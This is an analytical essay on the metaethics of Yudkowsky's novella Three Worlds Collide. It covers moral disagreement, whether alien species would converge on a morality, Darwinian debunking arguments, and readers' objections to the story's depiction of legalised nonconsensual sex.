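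Yudkowsky is not a realist by Shafer-Landau's test, because in his view hypothetical endorsement helps determine the moral standard. The closest view in Kantymir's survey is probably Sharon Street's, which holds that moral truth follows from a person's own commitments once they are brought into balance with one another. Kantymir objects that personal values can't account for the authority that moral claims seem to have. Yudkowsky would say that he feels that authority as strongly as anyone and has explained where it comes from.

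Readers took some years to reach this understanding. Yudkowsky worried that the posts had failed to convey his main point, and he later tried to explain it another way. In 2011 one of LessWrong's regular writers asked for help, complaining that the theory was set out in a private vocabulary across hundreds of posts and that Yudkowsky never gave his position on the standard questions. The writer finally made sense of it through Chappell's restatement. Two years later people on the site were still discussing why so many had apparently not understood. One reader blamed the argument itself, saying that Yudkowsky had spent most of his effort on what humans value and hardly any on the general claim that, for any kind of mind, morality is whatever it would value on reflection. People outside the site were less patient. Pigliucci (2013), a philosopher, begins *LessWrong on morality and logic*, a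 comment on a later debate there, by admitting that he has a hard time taking a number of the site's positions seriously.

### Moral Twin Earth

Chappell's original objection, in August 2008, was about disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob is only reporting what his own standard forbids, it is unclear what Sally is denying.

Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob can be wrong about what his own standard implies. He may have the facts about fetuses wrong, be confused about consciousness, or give weight to a religious upbringing that he no longer thinks should count. Bob and Sally also have good reason to believe their standards are nearly the same, as two humans' usually are. So each can sensibly tell the other, "You are wrong about the thing we both mean." This account works well for most human disagreements,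 but only because the standards overlap, and the Babyeaters' standard may not overlap with ours.

A thought experiment from the early 1990s tests this kind of case. It builds on an older one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the lakes is also called "water" but is a chemical other than H₂O. If travellers from Earth argued with the people there over whether water is H₂O, the argument would end once everyone learned the chemistry, because the two peoples had been using one word for two substances.

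Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what would happen if the word were "right" instead of "water". Suppose that human uses of "right" track one property, say whether an act has the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, where people feel more guilt and less sympathy, uses of the same-sounding word track whether an act obeys certain duties. Both peoples use the word to guide their choices and to praise and blame one another. The argument over water ended, but Horgan and Timmons thought that this one plainly would not, even after the travellers explained the difference to their hosts. The two peoples would go on arguing about what is right, and we would understand them as disagreeing. If so, the meaning of "right" can't just be the property that a community's use of the word tracks.

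They were aiming at realists who identified moral properties with natural ones, but the argument hits Yudkowsky too, since he also ties the word to a particular standard. The Babyeaters make a hard case because they fall somewhere between Moral Twin Earth and the Pebblesorters. Hardly anyone hears a moral disagreement between "this heap is correct" and "this heap is pointless". But the Babyeaters' word does everything that "good" does. They admire people for it, fight wars over it and punish those who fall short, and they send the humans a treatise to win them over, which would be an odd thing to do if they thought the humans had a different subject in mind. On the other side, the word literally means "to eat children", so the content seems to be built in, much as primality is built into a correct heap. Going by the word's role, one would translate it as "good", and going by its content one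 would not. (Whether the ship's software could tell the difference is another matter.)

The Confessor explains the intuition away by reminding Akon that human brains produce error signals whenever something human-shaped states a different opinion. People evolved among others who shared most of their values, so treating every moral clash as a disagreement was a good habit, but it misfires with aliens. This is plausible as psychology but weaker as an account of meaning, because what a word means depends partly on how its speakers are disposed to use it. If humans would keep telling fully informed aliens "No, you're wrong", that is some evidence that humans and aliens can share the word "wrong".

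### The price of calling it a conflict of aims

Yudkowsky accepts the consequence that Horgan and Timmons found incredible. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he writes that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and another whose only goal is to make pencils may get in each other's way, but they are not disagreeing about anything.

A test described by the philosopher David Chalmers makes this position easier to see. To find out whether a dispute is merely verbal, the two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything. Two people arguing over whether an unheard falling tree makes a sound will usually find that they don't. If Akon and a Babyeater stopped using "right" and "good", they would still agree that the children are sentient, that they die slowly and in pain, and that the custom no longer helps the tribe survive. They would also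 agree that one of them wants the custom to stop and the other wants it to continue. There seems to be no further fact for them to dispute, but they still can't both have what they want, so they could still go to war.

Chalmers himself doubts that the test works here. The two may really disagree but have banned the only words in which they could say so. Horgan and Timmons, who pressed the problem, came to treat moral judgments as genuine beliefs that don't describe moral facts. On this view, two peoples can disagree even though there is no moral property for either to be wrong about. Kantymir finds the thin notion of truth this requires unconvincing, and thinks it leaves Horgan and Timmons open to the charge of relativism too.

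If the conflict is only one of aims, the crew can still say, and mean, that the Babyeaters do terrible wrong, but they can't say, as they would like to, that the Babyeaters have overlooked something. Chappell, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, called this "a hefty bullet to bite". It seemed obvious to him that Bob and Sally could still disagree even if everyone knew what each one's standard implied and neither would ever change position.

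He also thought that the theory was wrong to make people infallible about their deepest standard. Under the theory, humans can be mistaken about nearly every moral question, but not about whether that standard, correctly worked out, is the right one, because "right" refers to it. Defenders on LessWrong replied that nobody knows their deepest standard well enough for this to matter much in practice. That is fair, but a Babyeater could learn every fact, hear every argument that could move it, and still wonder whether its people have been wrong all along. The answer is easily yes if it is asking about human rightness, and easily no if it is asking about the Babyeater standard. A realist thinks it could be asking a further question, which is the one that matters, while Yudkowsky thinks there is no further question. Much of their dispute comes down to this, and neither side seems to have an argument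 that would persuade the other.

It is also unclear when people disagree about what is right and when they mean different things by the word. Yudkowsky urges people not to dismiss one another as machines with different goals, and suggests that even a psychopath shares our standard if, fully informed, he would take a pill to be cured. One commenter guessed that plenty of ordinary people would take a pill that made them psychopaths, as long as they faced no social consequences. If that is true, some humans' standards may already differ more than the theory assumes.

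### How far away are the Superhappies?

The Confessor talks about both alien species in the same way, but what he says is better supported for the Babyeaters. Later in the same conversation he says that the Superhappies "aren't so far from us", and that humanity nearly took their path. Akon complains that all three species have empathy, sympathy and a sense of fairness, and that this only gives them enough in common to be horrible by each other's standards. On Yudkowsky's theory, sharing a standard is a matter of degree. Two minds whose standards overlap on pain can really disagree about pain, even if their standards for art don't overlap at all.

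That makes the child with the broken finger harder to dismiss than the Confessor allows. He tells Akon that if he wasn't worried before, he shouldn't be any more worried now. But the human standard includes the arguments that would sway humans, and the Lady 3rd has just drawn Akon's attention to one, which could be a good argument by human standards whatever question she herself is asking. The Confessor then asks whether Akon would prefer a life with no pain or sorrow and sex all day long. When Akon says, "Not... really", the Confessor tells him that he has judged, and that there is nothing else to consult. By Yudkowsky's own account there is much more to consult, since an exhausted man's first answer is only an estimate of what his values imply, and an hour's thought about that child might change it.

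## Would intelligent species come to share a morality?

When the Lady 3rd first addresses humankind on behalf of the Superhappies, she considers three explanations for why humans haven't abolished suffering: they made some mistake, they never thought the matter through, or their will really is different from that of her own people. If either of the first two is correct, humans should come to agree with the Superhappies once they have better information and more time to think. Moral convergence, the claim that sufficiently informed and rational minds would come to hold the same moral views, predicts this agreement, but Yudkowsky's plot depends on the third explanation.

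### Why the story's species diverge

Nobody in the story sets out the whole argument against convergence, but the Xenopsychologist and the Confessor supply most of the pieces:

1. Natural selection shapes what the members of a species most basically care about.
2. It favours whatever values led their holders to leave more descendants, and which values did so depends on how the species lived.
3. Species from different worlds lived differently, so some of their basic values differ.
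4. Reasoning can correct a creature's beliefs about the world and about what its values imply, but it doesn't replace the basic values.
5. Therefore two species can know the same facts, reason equally well, and still have basic values that conflict.

Moral realists mostly dispute the fourth premise, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the treatise that the Babyeaters send. The Babyeaters argue from what they take to be universal principles, because they realise that instincts may differ from star to star. A species that bears hundreds of children and eats nearly all of them puts each generation under stronger selection, they argue, so it evolves faster and should survive longer. The Lady Sensory answers that humans already select among millions of sperm and hundreds of eggs, and wonders whether the aliens could switch to something similar. The Xenopsychologist replies that they were eating their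 children millions of years before they knew what evolution was. They could also easily speed up their evolution even more by bearing thousands of children instead of hundreds, but they have never done so. The argument isn't why the Babyeaters eat their children, so refuting it wouldn't make them stop.

Akon complains that shared empathy and fairness have only let the three species horrify one another, and they are much of the reason the encounter goes so badly. Empathy makes three human officers vomit when the Engineer describes how the children die, and it leaves most of the Superhappy crew too distressed to run their ship. The Babyeaters' sense of fairness makes them punish anyone who spares a child.

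Akon concludes that humans will probably find nearly every species they meet unbearable in some way, though he admits that he has a sample of two. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4, that the next species will be another bad case. Even that figure depends on counting the Superhappies as a bad case, although the Confessor reminds Akon that their civilisation isn't hateful to humans, whatever humans are to them. If Akon counted only species whose way of life humans cannot stand, the chance would be (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 1/2.

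### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin had made a similar argument in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's, but he did not expect it to have a human conscience. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

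The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would surely "aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin replied in his second edition that many human peoples had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, so he doubted the bee would find a milder way. The Babyeaters are in the bee's position, and they don't want the milder solution they have in single births. Sidgwick assumed that an intelligent bee would care about the size of the hive and regard the killing as a means to that end. If the bee thinks the killing is sacred in itself, more intelligence will only help it see that the hive no longer needs the killing.

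Darwin's views only partly support Yudkowsky's, however. He thought that as small tribes joined into larger communities, reason would lead people to extend their sympathy to their whole nation and then to all nations. This is a kind of convergence, but it begins with creatures who already have sympathy and a tribe to apply it to.

### Street's dilemma

Darwin was explaining where conscience came from. Sharon Street, whose own view of moral truth resembles Yudkowsky's, used the same kind of explanation to argue against moral realism. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins with judgments that people make in almost every culture, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Street asks why we regard the death of our offspring as a horror rather than something to seek, and answers that creatures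 who felt otherwise left fewer descendants.

She thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral opinions, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks. When humans later acquired language and reflection, they built their moral judgments largely on these tendencies. She suggests that if we had evolved more as lions did, men would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them.

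Street asks how the realist's independent moral truths relate to the pressures that shaped our values. The realist can say that they are related or that they are not, and Street thinks both answers fail.

If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, then relying on our evolved judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. A realist will reply that people can reflect on their impulses and reject some of them. Street answers that reflection always tests some value judgments against others, and evolution influenced all of them. If most of our starting judgments are wrong, comparing them with one another won't bring us any closer to the truth.

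Evolution could have led us towards moral truths if ancestors who recognised them survived better. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She compares it with the adaptive link account, on which a moral judgment works roughly like a reflex. Touching a hot surface makes us pull our hand away, and judging that we should return favours prompts us to help those who have helped us. Animals that responded to help in this way did well whether or not the judgment was true. Street thinks the adaptive link account is far stronger because it requires no independent moral truths, is clearer, and better explains why people make these judgments and not others.

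A Babyeater philosopher could use Street's argument against Babyeater realists, explaining their beliefs by the overcrowded pen. On the tracking account, if selection rewarded our ancestors for recognising moral truths, it should also have rewarded the ancestors of other intelligent species for recognising the same ones. So a realist who answers Street with the tracking account has a reason to expect convergence, and discovering a real species like the Babyeaters would count heavily against the account.

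Realists have answered in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one side of the dilemma is harmless if a particular normative claim is true, and the other is harmless if it is false. Applied to pain, the reasoning might go like this. If pain is bad, evolution happened to push animals towards a truth by making them hate pain, and they needed no special ability to detect that truth. If pain isn't bad, many of our moral judgments are wrong, and a realist should be willing to say so.

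That reply supports only limited agreement between species. Any animal that feels pain will probably want its own pain to stop, and the Babyeater children run away from their parents. But the three species disagree about whose pain matters and how much it matters compared with other things, and hating one's own pain doesn't settle either question.

Another common reply is that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief, a result many people find absurd. As *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) explains it, evolution also shaped our judgments about what we have reason to believe. A defender of Street can answer that it's easy to see why an animal with accurate beliefs about tigers would outlive one with false beliefs, but much harder to see what an animal would gain from accurate beliefs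 about independent moral truths. But this answer assumes that we have good reason to believe in tigers, and evolution shaped that judgment too.

Street's premise also counts somewhat against the story. She remarks that creatures inclined to attack their offspring would soon die out, and their values with them. Selection should therefore eliminate most imaginable moralities, and the surviving species should have something in common, such as concern for at least some of their descendants. Yudkowsky needed an elaborate history to explain how the Babyeaters could have evolved.

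### Agreement under ideal conditions

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made the most ambitious recent case for moral agreement in *On What Matters* (three volumes, 2011–2017). He claimed that nearly everyone would agree about morality if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He thought that if thoughtful people kept disagreeing even under these conditions, this would be strong evidence against moral truths of the kind he believed in. In much of the third volume, he tries to resolve his disagreements with leading opponents, and some of these efforts are quite successful.

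The Babyeaters aren't a counterexample to this claim, because nobody in their society thinks under ideal conditions. They execute heretics, and the Xenopsychologist finds them even more prone to rationalisation than humans. Akon isn't in a much better position, since he admits to the Confessor that he has gone along with his society all his life and never thought the matter through for himself. A follower of Parfit could accept every event in the story and say that all three species still need to think much more about morality.

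Parfit attacked the fourth premise with an imaginary man who cares about his future suffering on every day except Tuesdays. The man knows that a pain next Tuesday will hurt as much as one on Wednesday, so he makes no factual mistake, and his preferences may be perfectly consistent. Most people still think something is wrong with his preferences. If they are right, a basic preference can be irrational in itself. Street later argued that if we imagine the man in enough detail, he may seem strange without being irrational. Even if Parfit is right about the man, it doesn't follow that the Babyeaters are irrational. The man draws an arbitrary line between two identical pains, while the Babyeaters have reasons, drawn from a whole morality, for thinking the children's deaths worthwhile.

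Parfit also answered Street by doubting that selection could explain the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally, since a parent who acted on it would have fewer surviving children. Perhaps people reach this belief by reasoning instead. A sceptic can reply that the belief is a by-product. Evolution made people care about their own and their families' suffering, and it also made them value consistency because consistent beliefs are useful. Together, these could lead someone to care equally about everybody. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough, because an egoist can consistently recommend that everyone be selfish.

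The Babyeaters make Parfit's position harder to defend. Their oldest rule forbids parents to favour their own children, so they have a kind of impartiality that most humans lack. This impartiality arose from enforcing the cull. Unlike Parfit's principle, the rule isn't about well-being, but the comparison suggests that impartiality is less reliable evidence of moral insight than it seems.

Other realists argue from how people's judgments change when they reflect. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a post criticising the site's confidence that robust moral realism is false, cites studies in which people gave more utilitarian answers, favouring the greatest total welfare, when they had longer to think, and fewer when they were under mental strain. It concludes that careful reasoning leads people towards utilitarianism and unreliable emotions lead them away from it. The post also cites patients with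 damage to a brain region important for emotional judgment, who give unusually utilitarian answers, but this might mean either that they reason without distraction or that they no longer feel something they should. All the subjects were human, so their reflection drew on human sympathies.

The same post appeals to the intuition that a society that pecked out infants' eyes, believing its religion commanded this, would be doing something terribly wrong even if every member approved. In a small Twitter poll, 82.6% of respondents agreed that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if nobody thought so. Yudkowsky agrees, because he takes "wrong" to refer to a fixed human standard. The intuition therefore fits both his view and realism. It also shows only how humans would judge such a society, not what its members would conclude after long reflection.

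Moral realism doesn't guarantee that intelligent species would converge. Some might be unable to discover the moral truths, or might discover them and not care. Parfit accepted the second possibility. He thought a psychopath's cruelty would be just as bad even if learning the moral truth didn't change him. The moral truths he believed in also have no causal effects, so a species could predict everything it observes without believing in them. On this view, the Babyeaters might be wrong about morality and never find out.

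### What every starfaring species might have in common

A different argument for convergence doesn't depend on moral truth. Interstellar travel requires huge numbers of individuals to work together for generations with machines that could easily kill them all. A species that couldn't restrain its violence, keep agreements and learn from its mistakes would probably destroy itself first. If so, any aliens that humans met would be able to cooperate. Akon relies on this idea when he assumes that the Babyeaters understand the Prisoner's Dilemma.

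Yudkowsky grants nearly all of the argument that they would. None of his three species still fights wars among its own members, and none of their ships opens fire at first contact. The Superhappies also share the human theory of evidence. When the Lady 3rd and the Confessor compare their offices, he tells her that Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is the same everywhere, just as any advanced species will discover the same periodic table. She agrees, and adds that because such laws are universal, they give no evidence of where they came from. Both offices use the same mathematics, but hers exists to help others and his exists to find the truth. She sees him as someone who refuses to help, while he thinks she commits the worst sin of his profession by taking command.

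Game theory has the same limit. It takes the players' preferences as given and works out what they should do, so it can show when the Babyeaters should hold fire but not whether they should eat their children. Its strongest reasons for cooperation also apply to those who can strike back or return a favour. The young in the pen can do neither, so a species could pass the filter while treating them terribly. In the comments on *The Super Happy People (3/8)*, the story's third part, a reader asked why nobody had mentioned the suffering of cats, chimps and dolphins, which have never been able to bargain with humans either.

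*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* describes a filter argument found in Babyeater fiction. In some of their stories, wise elder aliens explain that no species can evolve intelligence and cooperation without eating its babies, and that any species that somehow did so would destroy itself in war. The Babyeaters' history fits this theory well, since they overcame war sooner than humans did, but they have mistaken their route for the only one. A human who expects all advanced aliens to be kind may be making the same mistake.

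Some readers proposed pressures that would bring species closer together. One commenter on the third part expected civilisations to sign a mutual defence treaty, since each would have reason to believe that a stronger one existed. Friendly attempts to change one another's habits would then move them towards a common position. Another LessWrong commenter thought that a species must be slow to act against moralities it abhors, or it would tear itself apart, and that real humans would condemn the Babyeaters loudly and do nothing. When his opponent asked how humanity had then survived its wars over religion and ideology, he attributed most of them to disguised economic or other interests. Such pressures might well produce peace, or at least similar behaviour, but species can keep a treaty and still find each other's values appalling.

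The story also contains more agreement than Akon's complaint suggests. The Lady 3rd tells humans that they prefer pleasure to pain, truth to lies and peace to violence, and she is largely right. In the same comments, a reader called Michael Vassar pointed out that many humans can see Superhappy values as a purer form of their own, but Babyeaters don't see human values that way. Someone else replied that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too, but think that sparing the young would be far worse. If so, all three species agree that suffering is bad but disagree about what can outweigh it. Parfit could hope that further reflection would reduce this disagreement, though the story doesn't show that happening.

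### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky himself had warned readers against learning about the world from stories. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", a post from October 2007, he complained that people who heard him talk about advanced AI kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, as though these films were historical cases. A novelist has to choose one outcome instead of spreading probability over many, as a careful forecaster does. To show how badly a story written in probabilities would read, he wrote a mock adventure whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

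His warning applies to the Babyeaters. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier when that hypothesis is true. Suppose D is the hypothesis that intelligent species usually diverge, and C the hypothesis that they usually converge. The strength of the evidence is then

P(story | D) / P(story | C)

Yudkowsky had never observed an alien species, so he was as likely to write *Three Worlds Collide* in a universe where intelligent species come to share a morality as in one where they don't. The story therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether they do.

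Each new detail about the aliens makes them more convincing to a reader but less probable as a forecast, because all the details would have to be true. If five independent details each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. One reader of the third part of Three Worlds Collide found its many evolutionary explanations annoying on a second reading, because the characters always think of them after seeing the result. Another doubted that life could use one chemical system for both genes and thoughts, as the Superhappies do, because large molecules like DNA diffuse too slowly to carry messages at the speed of a reaction.

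A story can still show that an idea is coherent, or expose an assumption that readers didn't know they were making. A reader who thinks that empathy and intelligence must produce human morality learns from the Babyeaters that this needs an argument. Three Worlds Collide illustrates the argument against convergence but doesn't confirm it, and a novel in which every alien was kind would be equally weak evidence for convergence.

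### Where real evidence might come from

One source of evidence is convergent evolution, in which distantly related lineages independently develop the same trait. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both evolved eyes that focus light through a lens. If very different social animals kept evolving the same attitudes to one another, the third premise would be weaker. Some cases are encouraging. Vampire bats, for instance, share blood with hungry roost-mates, and do so more readily with those that have fed them before. But killing the young has also evolved many times. In 2014, the biologists Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard reported that males kill infants in nearly half of the 260 mammal species they surveyed, most often where a few males father most of the young. Similar circumstances seem to produce similar behaviour, whether kind or cruel, so a forecast about aliens would depend on how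 closely their circumstances resembled ours. We can't use animal behaviour to test the fourth premise, because bats and lions don't reflect on their values.

Human societies provide something like a test. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. People approved in 961 of the 962 cases they found. The agreement is impressive, but the Babyeaters, who value honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe, would probably approve of most of the list too.

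People in different societies agree less about the details. Around 2000, Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play a game in which one player offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who mostly work in family groups, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews. Offers tended to be higher where people relied more on markets and on cooperation outside the family. This roughly fits the second premise, though the differences presumably came from culture rather than genes.

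Changes in moral views over time might help the realist more. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that societies have moved in a liberal direction over the centuries, away from slavery, torture and conquest, and that moral truth best explains why so many moved the same way. But societies also copy, trade with and conquer one another, and many have grown richer, so their agreement may have little to do with moral insight. The best evidence would come from societies that had no contact but changed their views in the same direction for similar reasons. Even those societies would be human and start from nearly the same basic values, so Yudkowsky would expect much of their agreement too.

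## Why does the story's future humanity accept what readers find abhorrent?

In the fourth part of the story, the Ship's Confessor asks Akon whether he knows that nonconsensual sex was once illegal. Akon has heard of the old law, which he calls "the Prohibition". He assumes that everyone was glad to see it go, and imagines that flirting must have been dull for a man when the woman couldn't force herself on him. The Confessor then tells him the little-known fact that the survivors of the ancient world thought the future had gone wrong when their children legalised rape, and nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon is astonished that anyone could be so prudish.

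This short exchange is the story's clearest case of humans, rather than aliens, holding values that most readers find abhorrent. It appeared on 2 February 2009, according to MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Interlude with the Confessor*, and soon dominated the comments.

### The Confessor's past

When Akon guesses that the Confessor is very old, the Confessor draws back his hood and shows a face from before the peoples of Earth intermarried. Fewer than one in a million living humans were born on Earth before star travel and anti-ageing drugs arrived five hundred years earlier. Akon asks which side he took when humanity first debated whether to abolish its own suffering. The Confessor laughs, because he was a violent thief who sold hard drugs, and nobody would have asked his opinion. He had seen his older brother beaten almost to death, and the police barely investigated. He had also watched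 all four of his grandparents wither and die, and hadn't protested because he thought it was normal.

The world then got better without any single catastrophe. Wars and hunger declined, people had more to spare for charity, and the altruists began to run out of causes, until they came even to him. He explains the earlier failure with an old saying that someone with one bee sting will pay a lot to remove it, but someone with five cares less about removing just one.

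Akon asks the Confessor to deal with the aliens, since he seems the obvious choice as the only person aboard who has lived through emergencies on this scale. The Confessor refuses absolutely. He says the ancients remember too much disaster and are too cautious to take a bold path. As proof he cites the legalisation, when his generation still held much of the world's capital and was ready to turn on its own descendants over something those descendants consider harmless. By the end Akon agrees that the Confessor must never decide for humankind, though he couldn't explain why.

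Death ordinarily removes each generation from power. If nobody dies, the oldest and richest people could keep power forever and fix morality as it stood when they were young. The Confessor's "pact of immortality" prevents this by letting only the young govern. Franke, one of the story's first readers, pointed out that Akon is hardly young, since a Lord needs a hundred years' practice. The rule makes better sense if it disqualifies people for remembering a vanished world rather than for their age. The Confessor does warn Akon that he may be in the same position in another five hundred years.

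The rest of the conversation makes the pact look less wise. Akon insists that humanity would have done whatever it took to rescue the Babyeater children. The Confessor replies that people would have been horrified for a moment, then waited for somebody else to act, and then got used to it. He is speaking from experience, while Akon has only confidence in his own society. So the memories that make the Confessor unfit to lead also make him a better judge of what people will tolerate. One commenter said this exchange made them notice how often they made excuses. The Confessor says he will not fail again, and in the True Ending he breaks the pact.

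Akon also asks the Confessor how much he lost in the prediction markets by betting on the disaster he expected, and gets no answer. Such losses would settle less than Akon thinks, because a market can forecast whether a law will lead to more injuries or suicides, but people first have to decide which outcomes count as bad. Robin Hanson's proposal for government by prediction market leaves that decision to voters. If the young no longer regarded the acts themselves as a harm, the Confessor could have been right even if he lost every bet.

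### Why a good future should be frightening

Yudkowsky had published the theory behind the scene three weeks earlier, in *Eutopia is Scary* (12 January 2009), which imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but some of what he saw would also disgust and frighten him. We tend to miss this because history looks to us like a series of steps from absurd conditions to normal ones. Yudkowsky expects a successful future to disturb us in the same way "because it is better", not because it hides some dark flaw.

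He had tried to invent such a world for his own fiction by adding every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. For instance, he loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so this world has no textbooks, and discussing science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he began to find it seductive. He had designed his earlier proposals for the future to sound safe, with "everything voluntary" and clearly marked exits, and he started to wonder whether they mainly suited people who lived in constant danger.

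The next post, *Building Weirdtopia*, turns this into an exercise. Utopias and dystopias both leave readers thinking they were right all along, so Yudkowsky proposes writing a third kind of world that is strange but at least arguably better than the utopia. He works through public science as an example and leaves other subjects for readers to complete. Under sex, his utopia has no jealousy or shame and his dystopia bans prostitution and gay marriage, but he leaves the weirdtopia blank, a gap that the story's legalisation of nonconsensual sex fills. In the comments on part four, he called the legalisation "a pretty complicated Weirdtopia premise" and admitted that he had slipped it in partly because of an entirely different story.

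Yudkowsky includes warnings in both posts. He writes that most possible changes would make the world worse, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" a maddening non sequitur. In *Building Weirdtopia*, he adds that our existing moral sensibilities aren't necessarily wrong. Nobody says anything like this to Akon, who hears about the ancients' horror only as a reason not to let them rule.

A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary* raised a further difficulty. If a freezing European peasant from about the year 1000 were sent back a thousand years to Rome and its heated public baths, he too would be moving to a better life, but he would presumably be appalled by the pagan gods. So a world can be both shocking and more comfortable without being further along a path of moral progress.

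### Redrawn or abolished?

Yudkowsky added a note at the end of part four reminding readers that the story is fiction. He writes that in real life, continuing to try to have sex with someone who has said no is rape, whether or not they resist or suffer visible injury, and that he supports the law in drawing the line there. He calls it a federal felony, although rape in the United States is mostly a matter of state law. He also supports an exception for couples who have explicitly agreed on a different word for stop.

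Yudkowsky explained the imagined society further in the comments. He said its people had redrawn the boundaries of consent around the sexual self without obliterating them. There would still be things that a person shared only with someone they chose, and a point at which no meant no. Kissing a person against their will might be the serious violation there, though he thought it would be more like having a naked photograph posted online today than like rape, with its threat of injury and death. Violence during sex would strike these people as very odd. He acknowledged that none of this was in the story and invited readers to interpret it for themselves.

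In a later thread, one of his defenders distinguished between changing what people may do by default and letting them continue after an explicit refusal. Every society has some acts that people may do unless someone objects, and others for which they need permission first. These defaults can change. In upper-class England it was once improper to speak to a stranger without an introduction, and now it usually isn't. But an explicit refusal still overrides the default. Tapping a stranger on the shoulder is normally fine, yet it would be wrong to tap a woman who had asked you not to.

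Yudkowsky's explanation mostly describes a change of default. But in the story Akon says "nonconsensual" and the Confessor says "rape", and those words describe something worse. Several readers tried to reconcile the two by supposing that these people treat sex as we treat conversation, which anyone may start and the other person may leave. Years later, another commenter explained that the comparison fails because speech reaches people without force, whereas sex with an unwilling person generally requires force or the threat of it. A society that bans such force therefore keeps most of the old law against rape.

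### The objections

Some of the angriest criticism concerned the word "rape" itself. A woman who said she felt taunted into posting by the discussion wished that Yudkowsky had thought about how men have used rape to torture and dominate women before he tossed the word into a badly explained line about a more mature future. She argued that if he meant some other practice, he should have shown it in a scene instead of relying on such a loaded word. She also recognised the genre's habit of imagining ideal societies in which sex has no emotional commitments. Later scholarship on related questions includes an article on Chinese stories that treat sexual violence as a "thought experiment", published in a 2022 symposium on the subject in SFRA Review, a journal of science-fiction research.

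A reader who posted as Michael_E_Sullivan2 objected that the premise affects men and women differently. He thought many women would justifiably find it hard to treat it as a pure hypothetical, while the typical male reader of the blog could be shocked and still enjoy the puzzle. He said it should be possible to invent a premise with the opposite effect, but he had never seen a man suggest one. He also pointed out that no identified woman had yet joined that part of the discussion.

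Yudkowsky wondered whether men might be more shocked than women, because rape breaks men's rules about gentlemanly conduct and about how they compete for women. He couldn't tell from the comments, and acknowledged that his female readers might have been too offended to reply. His guess seems weak, because a man who is shocked by a broken rule can put the thought aside more easily than a woman who has reason to fear the act. The scene also softens the shock for men, since Akon pictures only women approaching him and apparently enjoys the idea. One commenter suggested mentioning that men would be at equal risk from other men, so that readers wouldn't picture only women having to defend themselves.

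The introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* warns readers about "some profanity and PG-13 content" but doesn't mention that the story's future humans have legalized rape. When MinibearRex led the rereading in 2013, a commenter called Edmund asked whether Yudkowsky's thinking about consent had changed, and whether the chapter would be better if it discussed the subject at greater length or left it out, but nobody replied in that thread.

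Other readers thought the premise got the direction of moral change wrong. One, who counted the novella among their favourite stories, noted that much of what we do that would have offended past generations gives more people rights. The history of consent is an example. In 2015 a speaker in Canada's parliament recalled that 33 years earlier some people had taken offence at calling forced sex within marriage rape (openparliament.ca, 2015). Canada made it a crime in 1983. Yudkowsky's own examples in *Eutopia is Scary* also shock us because the past protected too few people and animals: a man slapping a woman in a 1950 film, and a sixteenth-century crowd burning a cat for entertainment.

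That pattern has exceptions. For centuries English and American law let people sue over seduction or a broken promise of marriage, and many lawmakers abolished these claims in the twentieth century. The claims depended on the idea that a woman's worth lay largely in her chastity. Women gained far more from losing that idea than they lost with the lawsuits, though a Victorian father might have thought abolition left his daughters defenceless. Readers of the story need to know what its future society gained in a similar way, but the only benefit Akon mentions is better flirting.

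### Alicorn's question

In November 2009, LessWrong invited questions for a video interview with Yudkowsky. Alicorn, a regular commenter, asked what purpose the legalisation served in the story, or how he had come to write it. She had studied worldbuilding as a second major at university and thought he did it badly.

She thought a story could survive a weak element if it wasn't the story's point, nothing important depended on it, and it wasn't bad enough to distract the reader. Yudkowsky's settings meet only the first condition. His stories are about their premises, but a meeting of three species at a nova depends on a good deal of setting. The unexplained line about sex distracted her, and she found it hard to come up with an explanation herself.

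A defender suggested that the gaps were deliberate, because leaving something unexplained gives readers a sense of a large, strange future without committing the author to details that would probably turn out wrong. Someone else answered that the author must still know what is in the gaps, and that the gaps mustn't look like noise. Yudkowsky replied more humbly that he wrote his online fiction quickly and had never published a story that he would have considered sending to a science-fiction magazine.

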